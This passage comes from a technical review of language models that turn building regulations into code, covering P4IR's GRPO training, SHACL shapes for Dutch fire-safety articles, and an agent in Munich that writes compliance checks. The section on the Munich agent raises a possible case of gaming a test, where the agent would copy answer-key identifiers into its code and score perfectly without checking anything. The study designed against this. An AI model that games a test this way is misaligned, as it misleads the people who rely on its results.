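A draft with 60% precision and 90% recall gets an F3 of 86%, while one with 90% precision and 60% recall gets 62%. Both would get an F1 of 72%. F3 suits a drafting tool because a programmer can delete an extra line more easily than they can notice a missing one.

The team compared eight versions of the model, trained for 7 to 14 epochs (passes through the training data). The 10-epoch version had the highest average F3 without retrieval. Adding retrieved code raised F3 for all eight versions and helped most where the first draft had scored low. In the later versions, the scores for quantitative and qualitative clauses differed by at most 0.003.

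The small difference may mean that the model handles vague clauses as well as numerical ones. It may also mean that CodeBERTScore results don't reflect whether a script is good, since the metric measures only resemblance, like the F1 score in the New Zealand experiments.

In DataDrivenAEC's *Rethinking Compliance with AI* (2025), Jack Shi, the lead author, described BuildThemis as a code-assistance tool that gives programmers a draft to start from. Most of the work went into preparing and cleaning the data. Shi thought a small, accurate dataset could be far more effective for a specialised task than a large, messy one.

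### Which words matter to the model

A similarity score does not show which parts of a clause the model used. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, tested this by deleting words. They calculated how probable a fine-tuned model considered the reference script, then deleted one word from the clause and calculated it again:

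score of a word = log P(script | whole clause) − log P(script | clause without the word)

If the log probability drops from −50 to −53 when "headroom" is missing, "headroom" scores 3. A score near zero means the word made little difference.

One of their clauses requires at least 2.2 m of headroom in sheltered car parks. A script for it normally needs the figure, so deleting "2.2 metres" should make the reference script much less probable. The figure scored high in a model with 22 billion parameters. In the models with 3 and 7 billion, "headroom", "sheltered car parks" and the clause number, C.3.2.2, scored high instead. The 7-billion model was Mistral 7B, which BuildThemis also uses. This is only one clause, but it suggests that a draft may get the topic right without taking the limit from the text.

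The clause number contains no information about car parks, but it can help a model predict the script if the training data contains neighbouring clauses with similar scripts. For a clause on floor traps, only the largest model gave high importance to the number, 4.3.11d. Shi and colleagues suggest that this model had learned better associations. The model could equally have been memorising, which would not help with another country's code.

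The deletion test can underrate repeated words. One fire code clause requires buildings in category PG II with a habitable height above 10 m to have a fire engine accessway along a quarter of the perimeter or 15 m, whichever is greater. In the two larger models, "perimeter" scored far higher than any other word. But "perimeter" appears once, while the category and height limit appear in both the heading and the text. Deleting one mention leaves the other, so their lower scores do not show that the models ignored them.

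The researchers also left common words such as "the" out of the test. Some of their printed clauses seem to be missing "if" as well, as in "Horizontal offset, any, comply following requirements". If so, the test would not cover a word that often introduces a condition.

The same study compared three ways of fine-tuning five models of about 3 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, nearly always had the highest CodeBERTScore. LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, came next, and QLoRA, which also reduces the precision of the other parameters, came last. Models fine-tuned with LoRA and QLoRA relied on fairly similar words, with an average cosine similarity of 0.45, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. Their similarity to fully fine-tuned models was only 0.29.

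With QLoRA, scores rose with model size up to about 7 billion parameters and then levelled off. The researchers could not tell whether the limit came from QLoRA, the difficulty of the task or the varied coding styles in the data.

### P4IR and its two stages of training

The team's next system, P4IR, writes an outline instead of a full script. Shi and colleagues published it in June 2026 and revised the paper in October. The outline is a code skeleton, which lists the functions a script will need and the classes that group them, with nothing inside. One of their examples concerns an airwell, a shaft that brings air into a building. In Python it looks like this:

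```
class Airwell:
    def GetClearHeight():
        pass
```

The word "pass" tells Python to do nothing. A programmer would replace it with code that measures the height.

The researchers split 732 pairs of regulation text and skeleton into 664 for training and 68 for testing. The model was again Mistral 7B. They first fine-tuned it with LoRA, using the token-by-token penalty that works badly for rules.

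The second stage was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. GRPO scores whole outputs:

1. The model writes 16 skeletons for the same clause, with a high randomness setting so that they differ.
2. A program compares each skeleton with the expert's and gives it a reward.
3. The program turns each reward into an advantage, which shows how the skeleton compares with the rest of the group.
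4. Training makes skeletons with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

If *r* is a skeleton's reward, its advantage is

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

With four skeletons instead of 16, and rewards of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Older methods train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

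Two limits keep the training stable. Let *ρ* be a skeleton's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. The training maximises the smaller of *ρA* and the same product with *ρ* held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a good skeleton more than 20% more probable than before does not increase this value further. A penalty also grows as the model moves away from the fine-tuned version, which stops the model from losing what it learned in the first stage.

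### The reward

The main reward is the Jaccard similarity between the two skeletons. The program lists every class and function in each skeleton along with its position, so a function inside a class does not match a function of the same name outside it. It then divides the number of items that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. If the expert's list is {A, B, C} and the model's is {A, B, D}, the lists share two of four items, and the reward is 0.5.

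A skeleton also loses 1 point if it is not valid Python, enough to cancel the highest possible reward. It loses 3 points if it is shorter than 100 tokens and its length differs from the expert's by more than 25 tokens. For example, a 60-token skeleton would lose 3 points if the expert's had 300 tokens but not if the expert's had 75.

Without the penalties, the model collapsed after about 1,000 training steps, writing either invalid lines such as `defcheck_door_width(width):` or a single function containing only `pass`. Without the Jaccard reward, it showed no clear improvement and then slowly got worse.

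### Why GRPO worked best after 8 to 10 epochs

Shi and colleagues started GRPO from six versions of the fine-tuned model. They measured the results by tree edit distance, the number of classes and functions one must insert, delete or rename to turn the model's skeleton into the expert's, so a lower distance is better.

| Epochs of fine-tuning | Distance before GRPO | Distance after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
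| 4 | 31.72 | 30.48 |
| 6 | 32.96 | 28.13 |
| 8 | 25.93 | 22.24 |
| 10 | 29.24 | 23.00 |
| 12 | 24.38 | almost no change |

The researchers explain the pattern by entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is calculated as −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% to 1% split gives 0.06. After 4 epochs, entropy was high, and many of the varied skeletons were probably wrong. After 12 or 14 epochs, it fell almost to zero partway through each output, so the 16 skeletons were nearly identical. When skeletons are identical, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and GRPO has no signal for updating the model. The models with 8 and 10 epochs were in between.

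The explanation fits the mathematics of GRPO, but the results in the table could also have a simpler one. The 12-epoch model was already close to the best distance any version reached, so it had less room to improve.

The headline improvement, a 21.3% reduction in distance, is for the 10-epoch model, which had a higher distance before GRPO than the 8-epoch and 12-epoch models. The fairer comparison is with the best distance from fine-tuning alone, 24.38. GRPO's best distance, 22.24, is 8.8% lower, or about two edits per skeleton. The 732 pairs include no separate set for choosing between versions, so the researchers seem to have picked the best one on the same 68 clauses they used to report its score, which would make the result look slightly better than it is.

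GRPO also reduced the number of invented classes and functions (those absent from the expert's skeleton). The average fell from 21.6 to 18.6 per skeleton across all six versions. The median fell only from 15 to 14, so most of the gain came from the worst outputs. For a clause that limits travel distance inside a flat to 20 m, for example, the fine-tuned model had added more than 15 irrelevant functions to a single class, and GRPO removed most of them.

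CodeBERTScore barely changed during GRPO. For the 10-epoch model, precision stayed between about 0.834 and 0.840. Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning supplies domain knowledge and GRPO refines the structure.

### Against general models with one or two examples

The researchers compared the 8-epoch version of P4IR with five general models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7. P4IR received only the clause, while the general models also received the one or two most similar examples from the training set and an instruction to write only a skeleton. Token distance is the number of single-token edits needed to match the expert's skeleton, and Jaccard distance is 1 minus Jaccard similarity. Lower is better in every column, and the arrows show the change from one example to two.

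| Model | Tree edit distance | Token distance | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.46 → 37.97 | 809 → 803 | 0.924 → 0.918 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.40 → 31.54 | 608 → 594 | 0.909 → 0.897 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.00 → 31.37 | 1,234 → 1,284 | 0.956 → 0.952 |
| Qwen-3-Max | 24.15 → 24.21 | 411 → 395 | 0.881 → 0.887 |
| GLM-4.7 | 25.99 → 23.68 | 547 → 476 | 0.881 → 0.872 |
| P4IR, fine-tuning only | 25.93 | 638 | 0.753 |
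| P4IR, with GRPO | 22.24 | 385 | 0.708 |

P4IR has the best figure in every column, but its lead is large only on Jaccard distance, which measures the same thing as the reward it was trained on. On token distance it beats Qwen-3-Max by 10, which is less than the variation of about 24 between its own training runs. On tree edit distance it beats GLM-4.7 by less than two edits. Without GRPO, it would do worse than both Qwen-3-Max and GLM-4.7 on these two measures when those models are given two examples.

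Two examples in the prompt did better than one in 17 of 25 comparisons (five models on five measures). The second example lowered token distance for every model except GPT-5.2 and Jaccard distance for every model except Qwen-3-Max, and it raised CodeBERTScore precision for all five. Shi and colleagues say that it made the Claude models and GPT-5.2 worse, which they call "context pollution". That is true of tree edit distance, where only GLM-4.7 improved, but the second example usually helped on the other measures.

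One or two examples is also very few, since GPT-3.5 had about 30 in the New Zealand experiments. *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails* (2025) reports more than 90,000 experiments in which Google's Gemini models translated code between programming languages. The share of translations that worked peaked at between 5 and 25 examples. With more examples, the translations could still become modestly more similar to the reference code, but the share that worked often fell. A comparison of this kind should therefore try more than two examples and run the generated code.

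### In-house names

The general models' biggest disadvantage was that they did not know the names used in the team's code. One test clause treats two exits as a one-way escape if they are closer together than half the longest diagonal of the area they serve. Its reference skeleton includes a class called `SpaceOccupancyFactors`, although the clause does not mention occupancy. The skeleton for travel distance inside a flat includes a class called `UTParser`. A general model would not choose these names unless the retrieved example contained them.

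P4IR was trained on 664 of the team's skeletons, and some test items share their regulation text with training items. The researchers did not give the general models a list of the team's existing classes and functions, whereas Zheng and colleagues did provide their library of 66. Including such a list would show how much of P4IR's lead comes from training on the team's vocabulary and how much from interpreting the clauses better.

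Differences in naming also inflate the count of invented functions. For a clause about underground walkways, P4IR wrote a function called `CheckRuleWidth` where the reference had `GetLinkwayWidth`. Shi and colleagues consider the two equivalent in intent, but the reward gives no credit for the match, and `CheckRuleWidth` still counts as invented.

As a rough floor for the Jaccard distance, Shi and colleagues use the 0.63 that Xue and Zhang found between experts. Suppose that two skeletons each have 20 classes and functions:

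- at the experts' distance of 0.63, they would share about 11;
- at P4IR's 0.71, about 9;
- at GLM-4.7's best, 0.87, 4 or 5;
- at GPT-5.2's best, 0.95, fewer than 2.

This comparison does not show that P4IR works at an expert's level, although P4IR looks almost as close to the reference as a second expert would be. Xue and Zhang compared elements of logic rules, which are not the same as class and function names. P4IR had also learned the conventions of the people it was scored against, which a second expert might not know.

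Results from a related task suggest that the gap depends on what the score counts. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) compared how well models translate sentences into a logic that describes what agents can bring about over time. GPT-5.4 with a few examples scored 0.856 and a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.844, effectively a tie on 218 test items. Fine-tuning helped the small models a lot, raising one from 0.417 to 0.818, but only brought them level with GPT-5.4.

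The general models in P4IR's table are no longer the latest. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra for a similar translation task. It found that, without fine-tuning, only large, cloud-based general models reached usable accuracy, while 20 smaller models did much worse. Newer models would probably write better skeletons for Singapore's clauses, but they still could not guess `UTParser`. Privacy is a stronger reason to use a small fine-tuned model, because a company can run it on its own computers without sending designs or regulatory data to anyone else.

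### What a skeleton leaves out

The underground walkway clause shows how much of a rule a skeleton can omit. Singapore limits the gross floor area of a development, so a developer gains if some of the floor doesn't count. The clause exempts an underground walkway to a train station if its clear width is

- between 6 m and 7 m, with shops or similar uses on one side; or
- at least 7 m, with such uses on both sides.

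For a walkway wider than 7 m, only the first 7 m is exempt. The results depend on both the width and the shops:

| Clear width | Shops on one side | Shops on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 m | not exempt | not exempt |
| 6.5 m | exempt | not exempt |
| 7 m | exempt | exempt |
| 8 m | first 7 m exempt | first 7 m exempt |

Even the table involves a judgement. An 8 m walkway with shops on one side is outside the 6 m to 7 m range, but the last sentence of the clause seems to allow it.

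For this clause, the fine-tuned model produced a class full of functions named `GetIntersectedEle2` to `GetIntersectedEle10`. After GRPO, it produced a tidier class containing `CheckRuleWidth`. Neither this skeleton nor the reference contains the numbers 6 and 7. A function name could mention shops, but a skeleton can't show that shops on both sides raise the minimum width, or that the exemption becomes partial above 7 m.

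A programmer who filled in `CheckRuleWidth` with "at least 6 m" would exempt a 6.5 m walkway with shops on both sides, giving a false pass. The skeleton could still match the reference exactly and score perfectly on every measure. A skeleton also could not show that the hospital cancels the exception in the escape-route clause.

The law also changes in ways that a skeleton does not show. URA's *Refinements to Gross Floor Area (GFA) Rules* (2019), a circular from Singapore's planning authority, says that the exemption for walkways wider than 7 m "may be considered based on the merits of the proposal". The clause in P4IR's dataset gives an 8 m walkway a fixed exemption, while the circular leaves the decision to a planner. The same skeleton would fit both. A check based on the dataset's clause alone would also miss the circular's other provisions. The circular groups walkways with no shops together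 with those that have shops on one side, a case that the clause does not mention, and adds a minimum ceiling height of 4 m, a maximum shop depth of 14 m and conditions on opening hours.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that P4IR rewards a rule's structure, not whether the finished rule works. They also did not test the skeletons against the regulations themselves. They suggest rewarding the language model when its rules pass tests on building models, which would need a large collection of test cases, or trying the method on a stricter format such as LegalRuleML, where coding style varies less.

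Researchers working on other legal texts have had similar trouble with rewards. *LexReward* (2026) reports that, in GRPO training, rewarding correct final answers improved the answers but not the legal basis given for them. For writing style, a reward based on word overlap helped less than one from a trained reward model. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes using GRPO to train models to turn law into formal rules, with rewards from a formal checker. The checker could reject a walkway rule that contradicts itself, but a rule that gives 6 m where the law specifies 7 m is still consistent. To catch that error, the checker would also need test cases with known answers.

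## Dutch fire safety articles with exceptions, by way of first-order logic

The Singapore skeletons leave out a rule's numbers and exceptions. In *A Neuro-Symbolic AI Pipeline for Generating SHACL-Based Digital Building Regulations*, Donkers and Petrova (2026) of Eindhoven University of Technology had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write out both in full for articles about fire compartments in the Dutch building decree. The model translated the articles first into logical formulas and then into rules that software can run. A fire compartment is a part of a building whose walls, floors and doors should hold back a fire for a set time.

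### SHACL

The final rules are written in SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language), a web standard since 2017. SHACL checks linked data, which stores each fact as a thing, a property and a value, such as "room 12, height, 2.8" or "compartment 3, contains, room 12".

A SHACL rule is called a shape. A shape for a minimum classroom height of 3 m looks like this:

```
ex:ClassroomShape
    sh:targetClass ex:Classroom ;
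    sh:property [
        sh:path ex:height ;
        sh:minInclusive 3.0 ;
        sh:minCount 1
    ] .
```

The target selects the things to check, here every classroom. The path leads from each classroom to its height. The last two lines require the height to be at least 3.0 and at least one height to exist. A program called a validator runs the shape and lists the violations in a report.

The minimum count is easy to forget, but without it SHACL tests only recorded values, so a classroom with no recorded height passes.

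Real rules often need a longer condition than "every classroom", such as "every road tunnel tube longer than 250 m". Donkers and Petrova express such conditions with a SPARQL query inside the target, an extension that not all validators support. *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a working draft from the web standards body W3C, adds a target that can hold conditions without a query.

### From a sentence to a shape

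The pipeline has six steps:

1. A language-processing program called spaCy picks out the noun phrases in an article. It keeps "portable fire extinguisher" together, because matching "fire" on its own would bring in the wrong term.
2. A second program compares the phrases with the terms in several ontologies, including one for fire safety from a project called FireBIM. For the large ontologies, it keeps the ten closest terms for each phrase. All the ontologies together come to 188,557 tokens, and long prompts cost more and tend to worsen the results.
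3. Gemini receives the article, the phrases, the selected terms and a set of SHACL templates. It writes a mapping table that matches the article's words to ontology terms.
4. It writes the rule as a logical formula.
5. It turns the formula into a SHACL shape.
6. People check the result, with the help of a flowchart.

Gemini does steps 3 to 5 in a single answer. If no term in the ontology fits, it must make up a new one with a special prefix, which shows the maintainers which terms are missing.

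Giving the model a list of permitted terms makes a large difference. Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (*PolicyKG*, 2026) built a similar pipeline for a Thai university's policies and also tried it on 15 rules from the EU's data protection law. With the list, the model used the right property name for 11 of the 15 rules, compared with 1 without it.

### Why the formula comes first

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about things, their properties and the relations between them. It has symbols for "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). Paragraph 1 of article 4.50 in the Dutch decree requires every enclosed space to lie in a fire compartment. In logic:

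∀*x* (Enclosed(*x*) → ∃*c* (FireCompartment(*c*) ∧ Contains(*c*, *x*)))

For every *x*, if *x* is an enclosed space, there is a fire compartment *c* that contains *x*. In the formula, an arrow separates the condition on the left from the requirement on the right, like the "if" and "then" parts of a LegalRuleML rule. The prompt instructs Gemini to put the left side in the shape's target and the right side in its constraints.

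Donkers and Petrova report that models tend to confuse a rule's conditions with its requirements when they write SHACL directly. The resulting shape still runs. If the requirement "in a fire compartment" ends up in the target, the shape selects only spaces that already comply and never reports a violation. If the condition "enclosed" ends up among the constraints, every open area fails. An expert can check the first-order logic formula without knowing SHACL and can convert it to other formats, such as RASE.

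Donkers and Petrova did not run the same articles without the first-order logic formula, so their results don't show how many errors it prevents. Kaewsawee and colleagues' results suggest that models have the most trouble writing a formula for the sentences that need one most. Their model wrote a usable formula for 351 of 443 policy rules. For the other 92 it had to write SHACL directly, mainly because the sentences joined many parts or contained bullet lists. A fixed program converted the formulas to SHACL, so the model could not add errors at that step. On a sample of 69 shapes, the pipeline reached an F1 of 86.6%.

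### Two ways to write an exception

Paragraph 2 of article 4.50 exempts toilets, among other rooms. Let *A* mean "is an enclosed space", *R* "lies in a fire compartment" and *E* "is a toilet". The exception can go into the condition:

(*A* ∧ ¬*E*) → *R*

Every enclosed space other than a toilet must lie in a fire compartment. Or the exception can go into the requirement:

*A* → (*R* ∨ *E*)

Every enclosed space must lie in a fire compartment or be a toilet. The two formulas are logically equivalent, as a truth table shows:

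| *A* | *E* | *R* | (*A* ∧ ¬*E*) → *R* | *A* → (*R* ∨ *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | either | either | true | true |
| true | true | either | true | true |
| true | false | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | false |

The four rows cover all eight combinations, and the last two columns match in every row. Both formulas are false only for an enclosed space that is not a toilet and lies outside a fire compartment.

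The two versions can still produce different reports. If the exception is in the condition, the target doesn't select the toilet, so the rule doesn't apply to it. If the exception is in the requirement, the validator selects the toilet, tests it and passes it. SHACL's own report lists only violations, so the toilet appears in neither version's report. But software that lists every room it checked would leave the toilet out or mark it "not applicable" in the first version, and show it as "passed" in the second. Someone reading "passed" might conclude that the toilet lies in a fire compartment.

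Missing data can change the verdict too, because the truth table only covers facts that are either true or false. Suppose an exception covers rooms of up to 50 m² and a room outside any compartment has no recorded area. If the exception is in the target's query, the query finds no area of 50 m² or less, so the room is not exempt and fails. If the exception is a constraint with no minimum count, no value breaks the limit, so the room is exempt and passes. Donkers and Petrova raise a related problem with early designs, where it may still be undecided whether a building will have sprinklers. SHACL treats the undecided fact as absent and can't easily distinguish a violation from an unfinished model.

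They put exceptions in the requirement because they consider this closest to how Dutch regulations are written. The wording of article 4.50 arguably supports putting them in the condition instead, since it lists the cases to which paragraph 1 "does not apply".

### Article 4.50, one paragraph at a time

The full text of the article is in the working version of the decree published by IPLO (2025), the Dutch government's information service on environmental and planning law. These are the paragraphs that Donkers and Petrova used:

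| Paragraph | Content | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enclosed spaces must lie in a fire compartment | the basic rule |
| 2(a) | Paragraph 1 does not apply to toilets | adds "or is a toilet" |
| 2(b) | Nor to bathrooms | adds "or is a bathroom" |
| 2(d) | Nor to certain small technical rooms | adds a group of tests, one of them negative |
| 4 | Extra protected escape routes must not run through a fire compartment | reverses the requirement for these routes |
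| 5 | Open areas in use must lie in a fire compartment | adds a second condition with the same requirement |
| 8 | Paragraphs 1 and 5 do not apply to certain buildings for crops | adds an exception to both |

Paragraph 4 sets the opposite requirement to paragraph 1, although it looks like another exception because it begins with "in deviation from" paragraph 1. A rule that merely added "or is an extra protected escape route" would accept an escape stairwell inside a fire compartment, which the article forbids.

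The technical-room exception has the most parts. It covers technical rooms of no more than 50 m² that are not meant for combustion appliances, such as boilers, with a total load of more than 130 kW. With paragraphs 2(a) and 2(b), the rule for an enclosed space becomes:

*A* → (*R* ∨ toilet ∨ bathroom ∨ (technical room ∧ area ≤ 50 ∧ ¬(total load > 130)))

Gemini's shape for this exception has the right area limit but handles the appliances wrongly. It excludes a room if every appliance in it has a power of at least 130 kW. For a technical room of 40 m² outside any fire compartment, the results are:

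| Combustion appliances | Total load | Correct result | Gemini's shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 kW | pass | fail |
| one of 100 kW | 100 kW | pass | pass |
| one of 130 kW | 130 kW | pass | fail |
| two of 100 kW | 200 kW | fail | pass |
| one of 200 kW and one of 20 kW | 220 kW | fail | pass |
| one of 200 kW | 200 kW | fail | fail |

The table ignores a slip in the notation: the printed shape has list brackets after "not", where SHACL expects a single shape.

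The room with no appliances fails for the same reason that a classroom with no height can pass. With no appliances, none is below 130 kW, so SHACL treats "every appliance has at least 130 kW" as true and the room loses its exemption. The two false passes occur because the shape never adds up the loads. The room with exactly 130 kW fails because the article's limit applies above 130 kW, while the shape's applies at 130 kW or more. Donkers and Petrova nevertheless mark this combination as correctly converted.

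### Eight combinations, seven marked correct

Donkers and Petrova tested eight articles or combinations of paragraphs, sorted into five types of rule. Gemini matched the words to the right ontology terms in all eight.

| Input | Type of rule | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 4.50(1) | relation | correct |
| 4.50(1) + (2a) | relation, condition | correct |
| 4.50(1) + (2a) + (2b) + (2d) | value, relation, condition | correct |
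| 4.50(1) + (4) | relation, condition | correct |
| 4.50(5) | relation | correct |
| 4.50(1) + (5) + (8) | relation, condition | partly correct |
| 4.51(2) | relation, calculation | correct |
| Data needed for 4.50(2d) | availability of information | correct |

The last rule requires every technical room to have a recorded area, so a room isn't exempt just because its area is missing. But it doesn't require a recorded power for each appliance.

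Even the simplest shape, for paragraph 1, has a fault. It requires every zone that contains an enclosed space to be a fire compartment, but it has no minimum count:

| Zones recorded as containing the space | Correct result | Gemini's shape |
|---|---|---|
| a fire compartment | pass | pass |
| only some other kind of zone | fail | fail |
| none | fail | pass |
| a fire compartment and a storey | pass | fail |

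The shape's second test for a fire compartment has no effect under the SHACL standard, although Donkers and Petrova say it affects the result. That kind of test works only with a minimum or maximum count, and the shape has neither. The test also names the fire compartment only as a target, and SHACL ignores targets in that position. The shape would give the right result in all four rows if it required at least one containing zone to be a fire compartment and set no requirement for the others.

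Article 4.51(2) limits a fire compartment to four caravans "and ancillary functions thereof", with a total area of no more than 1,000 m². Gemini wrote a query that adds up the areas and compares the sum with 1,000, so it could presumably have added up the appliance loads as well. To check the limit of four, Gemini's shape counts caravans and ancillary functions together. The Dutch text can also mean up to four caravans plus any sheds or washrooms that belong to them. On that reading, the shape would wrongly reject four caravans with one shed each, because it would count eight.

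The combination marked as partly correct failed on paragraph 8. This exempts light industrial functions for growing or storing crops, if the permanent fire load (a measure of how much can burn) is no more than 150 MJ/m². A function in this sense is what a building is used for, while paragraphs 1 and 5 concern spaces. Gemini's shape looked for a space that was itself a light industrial function. In logic, it tested

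CropFunction(*x*)

when it should have tested something like

∃*f* (CropFunction(*f*) ∧ PartOf(*x*, *f*)).

No space in a properly made building model has that type, so the exception never applies. A packing room in a greenhouse business would fail the check for being outside a fire compartment, although the article exempts it. Every term in the shape still came from the right place in the ontology.

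Errors of this kind are common in SHACL generally. In *NL2SHACL-Bench*, Zhou, Bobet and Acosta (2026) tested four language models on 240 descriptions, each paired with a correct shape. They count two shapes as equivalent only if they give the same result on every possible set of data. The models nearly always wrote valid SHACL, but their shapes for complex logical patterns often weren't equivalent to the correct ones.

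### Checking by flowchart

Few building experts can read SHACL, so Donkers and Petrova wrote a program that turns each shape into a flowchart. The condition is orange and the requirement is blue, and an expert can click on a term to see its definition. The program follows fixed rules, so the chart shows the shape as Gemini wrote it, including any mistakes.

Swapped conditions and requirements are easy to see in the chart, but subtler errors can go unnoticed. The faulty crop exception produced an orderly flowchart, and Donkers and Petrova warn that such errors are hard to spot by eye. To catch the error in the technical-room exception, an expert would have to notice that the word "total" was missing. Even a careful reader would probably not see that the rule fails a room with no appliances, because that depends on how SHACL treats an empty list.

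Two other checks cover only the words in the shape. A program confirms that the expected SHACL elements are present. An expert can also list the terms that a shape must contain, and if one is missing, Gemini gets an error message and tries again. Neither check would catch a correct term attached to the wrong thing.

Finally, the researchers made two small data sets for each shape, one that should pass and one that should fail, and ran them through a validator. For the caravan rule, the failing set had four caravans of 250 m² and one ancillary function of 200 m², and the validator reported both the number and the total area as violations. This test can't settle whether the ancillary function should count towards the four, because the researchers had read the article the same way Gemini did. Two data sets per shape are also too few to cover the rows in the tables above.

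### The 2024 templates

Two years earlier, in *Converting Fire Safety Regulations to SHACL Shapes Using Natural Language Processing*, Donkers and Petrova had converted Dutch fire rules without a language model. They used spaCy to parse each sentence and find its main verb. In "An occupied area is located in a protected sub-fire compartment", the words around the verb ("is located in") determined which of five types of template to use. The words to the left of that phrase filled in the target, and those to the right filled in the constraint.

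The method worked for simple properties, relations between two things, and one longer condition, paragraph 3 of article 4.50, which requires road tunnel tubes longer than 250 m to lie in a fire compartment. It did not convert exceptions or calculations, and the parser sometimes misread phrases, for example by taking "portable" in "portable fire extinguisher" to describe the fire. The method also built its own term names from the words in the sentence, and someone then had to match these names to the ontology by hand.

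Gemini therefore extended the method considerably, to exceptions, sums and the matching of terms, but some weaknesses remained. The 2024 shape for occupied areas also lacks a minimum count, so an area with no recorded location passes. Gemini may have copied this omission from the templates in its prompt.

### What the test left out

The eight inputs come from only two articles. Donkers and Petrova chose them from fire safety rules that they had already filtered by hand to keep those the ontology could describe. Results would probably be worse for rules that need new vocabulary.

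They also combined the paragraphs by hand. The pipeline can't follow a reference to another article unless someone adds that text to the input, and it doesn't interpret tables. A table sets out which paragraphs of Article 4.50 apply to which uses of a building. For buildings that house animals, it omits paragraph 2, so the exemption for toilets doesn't apply. A rule based on the article's text alone would wrongly allow a large stable to have a toilet outside any fire compartment.

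Donkers and Petrova did not test paragraph 7, the article's closest equivalent to the hospital phrase in the escape-route clause. It exempts structures of up to 50 m² unless they adjoin others and the combined area is more than 50 m². A 30 m² shed is therefore exempt on its own but not if it adjoins another 30 m² shed. They report that the pipeline had difficulty with rules that have many requirements and exceptions, especially when these are nested several levels deep, but they don't give a failure rate.

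## Twelve building models in Munich, and how rule errors reach the verdict

Donkers and Petrova tested each of their rules on two small data sets they had written for the purpose. Whole building models are messier, because the people who drew them had no particular check in mind. In July 2026, Fuchs and colleagues published a study from the Technical University of Munich that used 12 such models. They built an agent, a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the result and decides what to do next. The agent wrote Python functions for 16 rules, and the researchers counted how often each function flagged the right doors, stairs and slabs.

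### How the agent writes a check

The answer key came from Solibri, a commercial checking program. For each rule, it supplied the identifiers of the elements that break the rule in each building. The researchers divided the 12 buildings into groups of four for training, validation and testing. The agent ran on GLM-4.7, one of the general models that Shi and colleagues compared with P4IR. The work on each rule went as follows:

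1. The agent receives the rule, its limits and the identifiers of the violating elements in the four training buildings.
2. It writes code, runs it on those buildings, compares the result with the answers and revises the code, for up to 15 rounds.
3. The finished function runs on the four validation buildings. A second agent reads the code and the error counts and writes a hint, for example that the function fits the training buildings too closely.
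4. The first agent gets up to two more attempts, and the program keeps the best version.
5. The function runs on the four test buildings, which neither agent has seen.

The hint must not name the elements that the function got wrong. Otherwise the first agent could copy their identifiers into the code and score perfectly without checking anything.

ARCEAK, the system for Chinese fire alarm rules, gave its models error messages but no feedback when a verdict was wrong. The Munich agent received both kinds of feedback. A finished function runs without a language model, so the same building always gets the same result. Writing and testing a function took between 4 and 57 minutes.

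### Scores on unseen buildings

The rules cover the first three of Solihin and Eastman's four classes. The F1 scores pool the results from the four buildings in each group and then average over the rules:

| Class | Rules | Example | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: stored values | 3 | stair treads are at least 280 mm deep | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| 2: simple derived values | 7 | spaces of 50 m² or more have at least two doors | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
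| 3: new geometry | 6 | two hinged doors in a row are at least 1,220 mm apart | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| All | 16 | | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

On the test buildings, the average function found 49% of the violations, and 42% of what it flagged was a real violation. Results varied widely by rule, with four functions getting a perfect test score and six scoring zero.

Some of the scores are easy to misread, because a function that reports nothing scores 1.00 on buildings with no violations. The function for the slab rule, which requires a thickness between 0.3 and 1.0 m, found every faulty slab in the training buildings. It then scored 1.00 on the validation buildings, which had no faulty slabs, and missed all three faulty slabs in the test buildings. Four of the 16 rules had no violations in the validation buildings, and all four scored 1.00 there.

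Three of those four rules account for the whole fall from 0.54 to 0.40, although Fuchs and colleagues interpret it as a sign that many functions fit the earlier buildings too closely. The 11 rules that had violations in every group averaged 0.50 in training, 0.43 in validation and 0.49 in the test. Most of these functions therefore worked about as well on new buildings as on old ones, and the agent had already failed to match the answer key in training. With only four buildings in each group, these averages could easily shift.

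### Text, data and geometry

The researchers checked the test errors by hand and found that crude geometry was the most common cause, affecting seven rules. The agent often replaced a shape with the smallest box that encloses it, or tested only a few random points. For example, an L-shaped room that measures 4 m each way and lacks a 2 m by 2 m corner has 12 m² of floor, but its box has 16 m². A function that uses the box could wrongly count the missing corner as space for a wheelchair. The agent also couldn't view the shapes it was building, so it couldn't see whether a clearance zone was in the right place.

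One geometric rule, which requires a circle 1,525 mm across in which a wheelchair can turn, had a perfect test score. Fuchs and colleagues conclude that geometry is not the barrier, since fitting a circle into a room's outline requires no assumptions about how the building was drawn. The evidence is thin, because the test buildings had only two violations of this rule. In the validation buildings, the same function found 1 of 22 violations.

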